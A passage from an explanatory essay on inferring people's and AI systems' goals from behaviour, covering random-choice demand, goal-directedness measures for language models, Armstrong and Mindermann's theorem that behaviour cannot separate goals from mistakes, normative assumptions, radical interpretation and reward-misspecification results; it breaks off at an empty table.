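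The participants had also been told in advance that all four features of the task mattered, so the study did not test whether the method can detect real indifference. In the simulations that included irrelevant objects, a language model selected beforehand the features a typical person would care about. The method can therefore distinguish people who don't care about a feature from people who aren't paying attention to it only with information from outside the demonstrations. This seems unavoidable, and asking people is a sensible way to get that information, although some may avoid the laptop only because the robot mentioned it.

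### Becker's random shoppers

Pooling many people's choices can hide the randomness in them. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined shoppers who pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) derives their average purchase. A shopper with income I who spends a random share α of it on a good with price p buys αI/p of that good. The average share is one half, so the average purchase is I/(2p).

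Someone who maximises x × y, the product of the two quantities, splits her money equally, like the neighbour, and so also buys I/(2p). Peck shows that the shares need not be uniformly random. If the average share spent on x is a at all prices and incomes, average purchases match those of someone who maximises x to the power a times y to the power 1 − a, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas utility function.

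Suppose a large number of shoppers each spend £4 on a random mix of rice and lentils at the prices the neighbour faced. Their average basket is (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Thursday, the same as his. Over many weeks, nearly all of these shoppers would violate GARP, but their average baskets would satisfy it. An economist who saw only the shop's totals could fit a utility function to them almost without error, though none of the shoppers has that utility function.

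Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated 43 random shoppers, each with an income of 100. As the price of a good rose from 1 to 2 to 4, their average purchase fell from 42.6 to 22.7 to 14.5, close to the theoretical 50, 25 and 12.5. Of the 14 shoppers whose purchases Peck lists, eight bought more of the good at a higher price at least once.

Becker wanted to defend economics against the complaint that people are not rational. Fresh Economic Thinking quotes his conclusion that demand curves slope downwards even under "a wide class of irrational behavior". A higher price shrinks the set of baskets a shopper can afford, which lowers average purchases even if nobody is trying to maximise anything. Peck adds that economists mostly want to predict average behaviour, so a rational average is convenient even if individuals are erratic.

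This defence is reasonable for prediction as long as the average share stays the same when prices change, but it does not extend to judging what people want or how well off they are. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues that Becker's result undermines welfare economics, which relies on choices to reveal how people judge their own interests. For example, if the price of rice doubled, the function x × y would imply that each shopper needed 41 per cent more income to be as well off as before. The shoppers would probably be worse off with less food, but their random choices do not support that figure.

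Other economists have found the defence weak even as an account of markets. According to Econlib, Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in 1962 that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone takes prices as given, so at least some people must act purposefully. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* also calls the defence weak, and surveys six experiments that instead used Becker's shoppers as the random alternative to utility maximisation.

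An observer who kept a separate record for each shopper would see the same person buy different baskets at the same prices. Changing tastes could produce that pattern too, so the observer also needs a way to decide whether a person, or any other system, is pursuing a goal at all.

### Telling an agent from a source of noise

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a Bayesian test. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer compares two explanations of its path. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, apart from some proportion of errors. Under the device hypothesis, it follows a fixed table that maps its last move and whatever is in front of it to its next move, again with some errors. Each hypothesis starts with a probability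 of one half. Orseau and colleagues average over the possible error rates, so neither hypothesis is favoured by a rate chosen to fit the path.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis also fit much better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The device hypothesis fit better when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent hypothesis fit better than the device hypothesis if the goal could change, but worse if it had to stay the same. An observer who insists on one fixed utility function can therefore mistake an agent for a device.

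Orseau and colleagues also tested a triangle that made 100 uniformly random moves. The test gave the device hypothesis a probability of 92 per cent and the agent hypothesis 8 per cent, but neither describes random movement. The path would have been about 20 times more probable under a third hypothesis, that all four moves are always equally likely, than under the device hypothesis. With equal prior probabilities for all three, this third hypothesis would have received a probability of about 95 per cent. The test compares only the hypotheses the observer includes, which is why Orseau and colleagues present its results as subjective probabilities.

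MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare behaviour with random choice. They take a candidate utility function and find the beta at which a Boltzmann-rational agent with that function would best predict the behaviour. The score is the average log-probability this agent gives to the observed actions, minus their log-probability under uniformly random choice. In their example, a mouse goes left or right and finds cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, these log-probabilities are −0.50 and −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because the best-fitting beta halves.

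MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. For a single choice between two options, the score is about (βΔ)²/8 when βΔ is small, so it shrinks with the square of beta, like the information about Δ. An agent that picks the better option 73 per cent of the time scores 0.11 per choice, while one that picks it 52.5 per cent of the time scores about 0.001. A mouse that badly wants cheese but cannot smell it scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the fitted beta can be negative.

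MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind blows it towards a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made more of its actions random. They then enlarged the goal to as many as four squares and scored agents that acted optimally. The agents' scores against the true reward function fell as the goal grew, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the algorithm instead searched for the utility function with the highest score, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true one, so the search attributed a narrower goal to the agents than the one they were optimising for.

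The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. If the function may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, for the same reason that a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour. If the function leaves out what the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can change when the agent's circumstances do, and that computing it requires running other policies in the same environment.

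Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a utility function in advance by asking how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a random reward function than from being drawn at random itself. A classifier trained on small artificial environments could partly separate the two kinds of policy, and the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. They also trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations to distinguish versions trained with feedback on every word fragment from versions trained with feedback on only one or ten fragments. That classifier detects a difference in training, which is only indirect evidence about goals.

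Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so every path is equally good and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in that case, which is fair if zero means that the grid provides no evidence.

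Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. A measure that depends on the observer's hypotheses can still be useful, because anyone who repeats Orseau and colleagues' calculation with the same hypotheses and prior will get the same answer.

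A low score can also result from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model would score two-thirds.

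Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 did not fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. This is evidence of something like carelessness rather than inability. But the experimenters gave the models their goal, so we can't tell from a low score whether a model was indifferent to the task or pursuing something else.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the moves and the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids to a goal square. The model made more errors in larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors came from difficulty rather than a bias toward certain directions. The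 researchers could decode a rough map of the grid from the activations, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that look like noise on the real grid may therefore be sensible given the model's inaccurate map.

Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. An observer who considered only the goal square would count these moves as random errors. But the model could have been somewhat attracted to keys, or could have wrongly expected to need one, and the moves alone are not enough to tell which.

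## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Even watching GPT-OSS-20B in every possible grid would not settle why it picks up useless keys. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that any behaviour can be explained by different combinations of goals and mistakes. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

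An observer who knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every situation can learn nothing more from the agent's behaviour. Any uncertainty that remains about the agent's goals is therefore not due to a lack of data.

### Five accounts of a smoker

Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. To keep her policy short, assume she is only ever in three situations. When there are cigarettes in front of her, she smokes. When a friend asks if she wants to stop, she says yes. When it rains, she takes an umbrella. The table gives five accounts of her, each with a behavioural model and rewards for her three actions. The alternatives (not smoking, saying no, leaving the umbrella) all have a reward of zero.

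| Account | How she acts | Smoking | Saying yes | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | Does these three things whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximiser | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimiser | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Craving | Smokes whatever the rewards, otherwise picks the highest | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed craving | Smokes whatever the rewards, otherwise picks the lowest | 1 | −1 | −1 |

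Every account predicts exactly what she does, but a household assistant trying to increase her reward would act differently under each. It would buy her cigarettes under the maximiser account and throw them away under the craving account. Under the reversed craving account, it would buy the cigarettes and hide the umbrella.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the fixed-habit, maximiser and minimiser accounts degenerate because an observer can build them from any policy without learning anything about the person. The maximiser account could still be true of some smokers, who enjoy cigarettes and say they want to stop only to end the conversation. But applied to everything a person does, it assigns a reward of 1 even to missing a train or burning dinner.

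### Every reward function fits every policy

A behavioural model, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a behavioural model p that makes the pair compatible with π. One such p returns π whatever reward function it receives.

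The observer does not need a p that ignores its input. A behavioural model p describes what the woman would do under every possible reward function, but she has only one, so her policy π fixes the model's output for only one input. The observer can pick any R, require that p(R) = π, and let p be a perfect maximiser for every other reward function.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of her policy given a reward function is

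P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over behavioural models. The observer can't calculate it without P(p), the probability of each behavioural model before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless someone adds a further assumption.

### What a wrong guess can cost

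The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy available. An assistant that doesn't know the woman's reward function could look for a policy with low regret under every reward function she might have, but there is a limit to how low it can keep the regret across all of them.

Take any reward function R and its reverse, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy collects M in total, the worst collects m, and the assistant's policy collects v. Its regret under R is M − v. Under −R the best possible total is −m and the assistant collects −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the most that any policy could lose under R. At least one of them must be half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives

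max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose the assistant decides each week whether to order cigarettes. Ordering is worth 1 to the woman if she wants them and −1 if she doesn't, and not ordering is worth 0. If the assistant always orders or never orders, it may lose 1 a week. If it orders every other week, it loses an average of ½ a week whether or not she wants them, and no policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar example, in which an agent can do no better than alternate between two states and so loses half the attainable value.

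The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents whose reward signal may be faulty. For every true reward function and fault, a reversed reward function with a matching fault produces the same signal. Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a signal that may be faulty in any way has no connection to the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the woman's policy as the faulty signal. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted their paper, thought this step added little to the earlier theorem and that the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

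The bound concerns the worst case and applies only if the observer considers both R and −R plausible. Few people would in the umbrella example, so the natural next step is to rule out far-fetched explanations.

### The simplicity argument

Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs the object.

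Any compatible pair already contains the woman's policy, because applying p to R produces it. A program that outputs the pair needs only a few extra instructions to output one of the degenerate accounts:

- For the fixed habit, return the policy whatever the rewards, and set all rewards to zero.
- For the maximiser, give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest reward.
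- For the minimiser, build the maximiser and reverse both parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a fourth conversion, which reverses both parts of the original pair. They call a language c-reasonable if none of the four conversions ever adds more than c to the complexity:

K(F(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c, for each conversion F and every pair (p, R)

In a c-reasonable language, converting the simplest pair compatible with the woman's policy, whatever that pair is, into any of the degenerate accounts adds at most c to its complexity. Each degenerate account is therefore at most c more complex than the simplest possible account.

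The fourth conversion uses the reverse of a behavioural model p, written −p, which does with any reward function R what p would do with −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair (−p, −R) is compatible too. Reversing it again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs can differ by at most c. In the woman's case, the two pairs have no obvious difference in complexity, because the descriptions of craving and reversed craving differ only in the word "highest" or "lowest" and in the signs of three numbers.

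These results are proved, but how much they matter depends on the size of c, for which Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure. They call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low. The NIPS reviewer objected that a similar constant in the draft could be large, which would let an enormous number of pairs count as nearly simplest. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits make an account about a million times less probable. The proof does not rule out that the craving account is the simplest and that the degenerate accounts each need 20 bits more. Occam's razor would then strongly favour the craving account over the degenerate ones, though not over the reversed craving account.

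An AI system that maximises the wrong reward function may do great harm, even if that function predicted everything a person did. In physics, a tie between theories with the same predictions would do no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but the essay points out that anyone could use either to make predictions.

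### Whether the sensible account is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann call an account "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational. To show that Occam's razor picks the wrong account, they also need the reasonable account to be substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments for this, but they have no proof.

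One argument is that a sensible account of a real person needs more detail than the simple accounts of the woman's behaviour. Under the fixed habit and maximiser accounts, her regret is zero in every situation, and under the minimiser account it is always 1. Under the craving account, it is 1 when there are cigarettes on the table and zero otherwise. A sensible account of a real person would need a regret figure for every situation, including those affected by anchoring bias. For example, people who have just thought of the last digits of their social security number offer more for goods if the digits are high. The account would have to include how large this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people.

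Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account requires many choices that the policy does not determine. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. A particular account of the woman therefore contains information about its writer as well as about her. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

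The argument from detail is incomplete, because the woman's full policy is also very complex, and every degenerate account contains all of it. An account can contain more information than a policy without needing a longer program. The shortest program that prints a century of tide tables probably calculates the moon's orbit, although the moon doesn't appear in the tables. Similarly, if people's brains work by pursuing goals with certain weaknesses, the shortest program for a person's policy might calculate it from those goals and weaknesses. A sensible account would then be about as simple as any account could be.

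Disagreement between cultures does not settle the question either. If there were a thousand acceptable accounts of a person's goals and mistakes, picking one would take only about ten bits of information, and an observer who was happy with any of them would not need those bits. The long search for a theory is some evidence, but nobody has written a program for a person's complete policy either.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a better reason to believe the conjecture. He argues that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, not from a rational agent with some noise added. If so, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour would probably imitate those processes, and nothing in it would be labelled as a goal or a mistake. Dividing it sensibly into goals and mistakes would take extra instructions, though nobody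 knows how many. The conjecture is plausible but much less secure than the rest of the argument. The NIPS reviewer called an earlier version of it a strong assumption without justification, then raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

Other ways of measuring simplicity have not obviously helped. A measure that also counts running time does not penalise the fixed habit, which runs as quickly as the policy itself. The maximiser account is slower because it has to compare every available action with what the policy does, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a programming shortcut that speeds up the other two accounts. Requiring the reward function and behavioural model to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but it would still allow mixtures, such as one that treats some of the woman's actions as fixed habits and gives a reward of 1 to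 the rest.

The choice of programming language matters as well. An account's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the craving account and every other account needs a very long program. Occam's razor would then favour the craving account only because the designer had built that preference into the language. A language with built-in terms for craving and regret would have a milder form of the same problem. What counts as a reasonable language is still an open question in the theory of complexity generally, so Armstrong and Mindermann can't be blamed for not settling it, but their result depends on the answer.

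### Why more environments do not help

If the observer knows the behavioural model, watching someone in new environments can help a great deal. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the observer also knows a Boltzmann-rational agent's discount rate and environment, the agent's behaviour identifies its reward function except for a potential. A potential is a number for each state that the agent in effect gains on arriving and loses on leaving. The student's real reward function and the one in which she simply likes revising differ only by a potential, and cancelling the exam would reveal which is right.

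When the behavioural model is unknown, observing the woman in a new environment doesn't rule out any of the accounts, because each can be extended to fit what she does there. Suppose a friend hides the cigarettes and she drives ten miles to buy more. The maximiser account gives the drive a reward of 1, the minimiser account gives it −1, and the craving account attributes it to the craving. If she then pays £200 for a course on giving up smoking, the maximiser account gives that a reward of 1 too. Reward functions this flexible can fit any behaviour, as utility functions over whole histories can.

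An observer can make new environments informative by restricting the reward function. For example, the observer might assume that smoking has the same reward wherever it happens and that paying for a course to quit has no reward of its own. A maximiser who likes smoking would then have no reason to pay for the course. The restriction is sensible, but the observer has to assume it rather than infer it from behaviour, because unrestricted reward functions fit the behaviour equally well.

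*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the records has the same chance of choosing each action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified restrictions could distinguish the worlds. Experiments help an observer who, like most real observers, has seen only part of a person's policy, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the person would do in every experiment.

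### Asking her, or looking inside her head

The woman has told her friend that she wants to stop. Her answer is part of her policy, so all five accounts explain it. Under the maximiser account, she says yes because she likes saying yes. Most people would take her answer as good evidence that she wants to stop, but to use it that way, the observer has to assume something about how her words relate to her wishes.

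This assumption has to allow for exceptions. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, imagines threatening someone with a gun and telling them to report that they are maximally happy. An observer who models people as perfectly rational would conclude that the person enjoys being threatened. Engineers could train a machine to recognise lies, but *Normative assumptions*, an essay on the same problem, notes that they would need examples labelled by people, which it describes as just asking humans again at another level.

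Evidence from the brain differs from evidence from behaviour, because two people with the same policy can have different internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense under both.

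If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer could tell the two goals apart from the code even when both versions take the same action, provided that the variable called "chance of winning" really stands for that. A programmer's labels are usually accurate, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. If a scan shows strong activity in one region whenever the woman lights a cigarette, the observer still has to decide whether to call that activity a desire or a craving.

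The theorem is only about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to brain evidence, but using that evidence still requires an assumption about what counts as wanting something. Brain evidence may make that assumption easier to check. An observer could first look at the brain region during choices where nobody disputes what the person wants, such as taking an umbrella in the rain, and then see whether it responds the same way when she smokes.

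### Predicting people is not enough to help them

Christiano described much the same difficulty before Armstrong and Mindermann did, and Armstrong acknowledged that he had rediscovered Christiano's ideas. In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this version, which leaves out every practical obstacle, remains wide open.

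Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the woman would still light a cigarette whenever she would. To do better than she does, an assistant needs a model of her mistakes so that it knows which parts of her behaviour to leave out, and accuracy can't show which model of mistakes is right. Searching for what the human brain is optimising would not help much either. Christiano suspects that the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask what someone wants.

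Simple models of error have worked well enough in narrow areas where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another. The Google Maps recommendations succeeded in this area, since most drivers want to arrive soon and rarely take a bad route on purpose. Christiano doubts that simple models of error would work for designing a city or running a company.

The model of mistakes also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement leads the woman to smoke twice as much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that her behaviour fits two descriptions. In one, she is perfectly rational, and her reward function assigns more reward to smoking after the advertisement. In the other, her reward function is unchanged, and the advertisement overrides it. The same ambiguity affects help that she did not ask for. An assistant that locks away her cigarettes serves her goals under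 the craving account but defeats them under the maximiser account. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that fully served an irrational person's preferences might take control away from them.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Since behaviour alone can't explain this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call an assumption normative if it favours one account of a person's goals and mistakes over another when both predict the same behaviour.

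Two such assumptions are enough to choose among the five accounts of the smoker. If she is telling the truth about wanting to stop, smoking has a lower reward for her than not smoking, which leaves only the minimiser and craving accounts. If she also gets what she wants in most situations, that rules out the minimiser account. Both assumptions are ordinary, but they cannot be inferred from her behaviour alone.

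Whether we call a change in behaviour biased or rational depends on what we think people care about. *Normative assumptions* compares three sales in which something other than the product changes what a buyer will pay. In the first, the buyer has just heard a random number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented the buyer in private. In the third, the seller does the same while the exchange is broadcast to the world. The essay calls the effect of the number a bias, the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult something in between. The change in behaviour could be the same in all three cases, but we judge the first differently because we don't think people care about random numbers.

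Shared assumptions can still fail to settle a case. A discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee and has never taken heroin. One observer decides that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not depend on it. Another decides that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because anyone who tried it would act as if they wanted more. The second observer assumes that people know better what they like after trying it. That principle often works, but nearly everyone would reject applying it to heroin, and a sensible set of assumptions would have to include that exception.

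These assumptions may help an observer discover what someone wants, or they may partly define it. Armstrong (2019) takes the second view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. A commenter had objected that a person who competently pursues a good outcome is surely physically different from one who incompetently pursues a bad one, even if simplicity can't separate the two descriptions. Armstrong replied that having certain preferences is not a fact about the world but an interpretation that we choose to adopt. This answers the objection but changes what the earlier results mean. If there is no fact about what the woman wants, an observer who picks the wrong account has chosen an interpretation that she and most other people would reject, rather than made a factual error about her.

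### The principle of charity

Philosophers worked on a similar problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. This interpreter has more information than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, but Lewis still thought the interpreter would need principles to get from the physical facts to the mental ones.

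Two of Lewis's six principles matter most here. According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. According to the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by the interpreter's own standards. Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis drew on, wanted an interpretation that makes a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis preferred a version that allows for Karl's circumstances, so if Karl has had misleading evidence, the interpreter should attribute to him the false beliefs the interpreter would have formed in his place.

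Charity rules out both the minimiser and reversed craving accounts, since nobody ought to want to get wet. Choosing between the maximiser and craving accounts is harder because the principles conflict. The Rationalization Principle favours the maximiser account, which gives the woman a reason for every cigarette, while Charity favours the craving account, at least if the interpreter thinks people ought to value their health. Lewis expected such conflicts and gave the example of a compulsive thief, whose confused desires fit no interpretation perfectly. Several compromises may then be equally good, and Lewis accepted that the thief's desires are to that extent indeterminate.

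Lewis refused to accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not such a proof, because their degenerate accounts violate charity. Lewis would say that those accounts do not describe desires, since the principles are part of what "desire" means. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, because Lewis also thinks an observer needs more than behaviour. They would add that anyone building a machine to infer desires has to write the principles down.

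Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, object that the results of charitable interpretation depend on the interpreter. Interpreters with different values will interpret the same person differently; a smoker's sister and the smoker's doctor, for example, may reach different conclusions. Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would make the principles of interpretation more precise. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing version of decision theory has at least one of three problems: it leaves several interpretations open, demands more consistency than real people have, or requires information that the physical facts do not provide.

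In their example of the first failure, a woman called Karla would be equally pleased to learn that it will snow in London and her career will succeed, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and her career will succeed. In the decision theory that Lewis and Davidson used, even a complete list of Karla's preferences may not determine which of these she thinks more likely. Thinking one more likely but desiring it less can produce the same preferences as the reverse. Beliefs and desires can therefore trade off against each other even in a perfectly consistent person, as they do in Alice's poker game.

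Davidson worried less than Lewis about rival interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that Davidson compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of recording the same temperatures. The comparison doesn't fit the smoker. Converting one temperature scale into the other loses nothing, but an assistant has to decide whether to buy the cigarettes, and that decision depends on which interpretation it accepts.

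Daniel Dennett offered a more practical form of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses alongside Lewis's. An observer who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If the predictions are reliable, the observer is entitled to talk about its beliefs and desires. The stance correctly predicts the smoker's choice about the umbrella. If the observer assumes that she ought to want good health, it fails to predict her smoking, and the observer has to explain that by the effects of nicotine, which gives the craving account. But the craving account predicts her behaviour no better than the maximiser account does, so the case for it rests on the assumption that she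 ought to want good health.

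## What happens when the assumed model of mistakes is wrong

Suppose a woman spends 99 days on a boring task because it will get her something she badly wants on day 100. An observer who assumes that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A second observer knows what she is working for but has a slightly wrong idea of how she plans. This observer expects her to take two days off and is right on only 98 days. Anyone who chose between the two models by their accuracy would pick the one that is wrong about what she wants. If a short cut to the goal then appeared, the first observer would wrongly expect her to ignore it.

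An observer has to assume some model of how people behave, and any model simple enough to use will be wrong somewhere. The error matters much less if a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward function. Two groups of researchers have studied mathematically whether it does and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Comparing reward functions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define what it means for a behavioural model to be robust. Let g be the process that really turns a person's reward function into a policy, and let f be the model the observer assumes. If the person's reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). The model is misspecified if f and g differ. It is robust to this misspecification, within a margin ε, if R′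 is always within ε of R. (Some further conditions exclude odd cases. For example, f must be able to produce every policy that g can, or the observer might meet behaviour that no reward function explains.)

The definition needs a measure of the distance between two reward functions, and the straight-line distance between their lists of rewards is a poor one. Doubling every reward moves the list a long way but does not change the ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two almost identical lists with opposite rankings.

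Skalse and Abate convert each reward function to a standard form before comparing it with another. The conversion removes everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies and scales the rest to a length of 1. Their distance is half the straight-line distance between the two standard forms. It is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, a machine that maximised the inferred reward function would lose little, as measured by the true one. If it is large, the machine would lose a lot on some choices.

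By this measure, a model of exact optimality is not robust to any misspecification if the margin is small enough. Reward functions with the same best policy can rank all the other policies differently, so the observer may infer a reward function far from the true one even when the model is right. Boltzmann rationality does not have this problem, but it is fragile in other ways.

### A wrong discount rate

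If the observer assumes a discount rate that is wrong by any amount, however small, Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. The theorem covers exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and almost any other model in which people discount at a constant rate. It excludes only environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions that are 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, which means almost unrelated. (Strictly, their formula puts orthogonal reward functions about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 is the distance from any reward function to one that is indifferent between all policies.)

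The reason is potential shaping, a way of moving reward between earlier and later steps. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by taking action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of γ, that later loss is worth γΦ(s′) now, so the two cancel. Over a whole path, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot affect. The observer therefore does not need to know which potential is right, as long as the discount rate is right and the environment stays the same.

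If the agent's real rate is γ′ instead, the terms no longer cancel. Besides the constant, each path also gets

(γ − γ′) × [Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent visits. This is a bonus for visiting states with a high potential. Since the observer can choose any potential, the bonus can be as large as we like, even if γ and γ′ differ by very little.

The student's real discount rate is 0.9, so revising is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 to her, and the film is worth 1. Suppose the observer is right about the film's reward and her beta but assumes a discount rate of 0.89. To match her behaviour, the observer needs rewards for revising and for the exam that are together worth 1.7 at that rate. One solution leaves the exam at 3 and raises the reward for revising to −0.97. The other solutions add a potential x to the prepared state.

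| Potential x | Reward for revising | Reward for the exam | Worth of revising at 0.89 | Worth of revising at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
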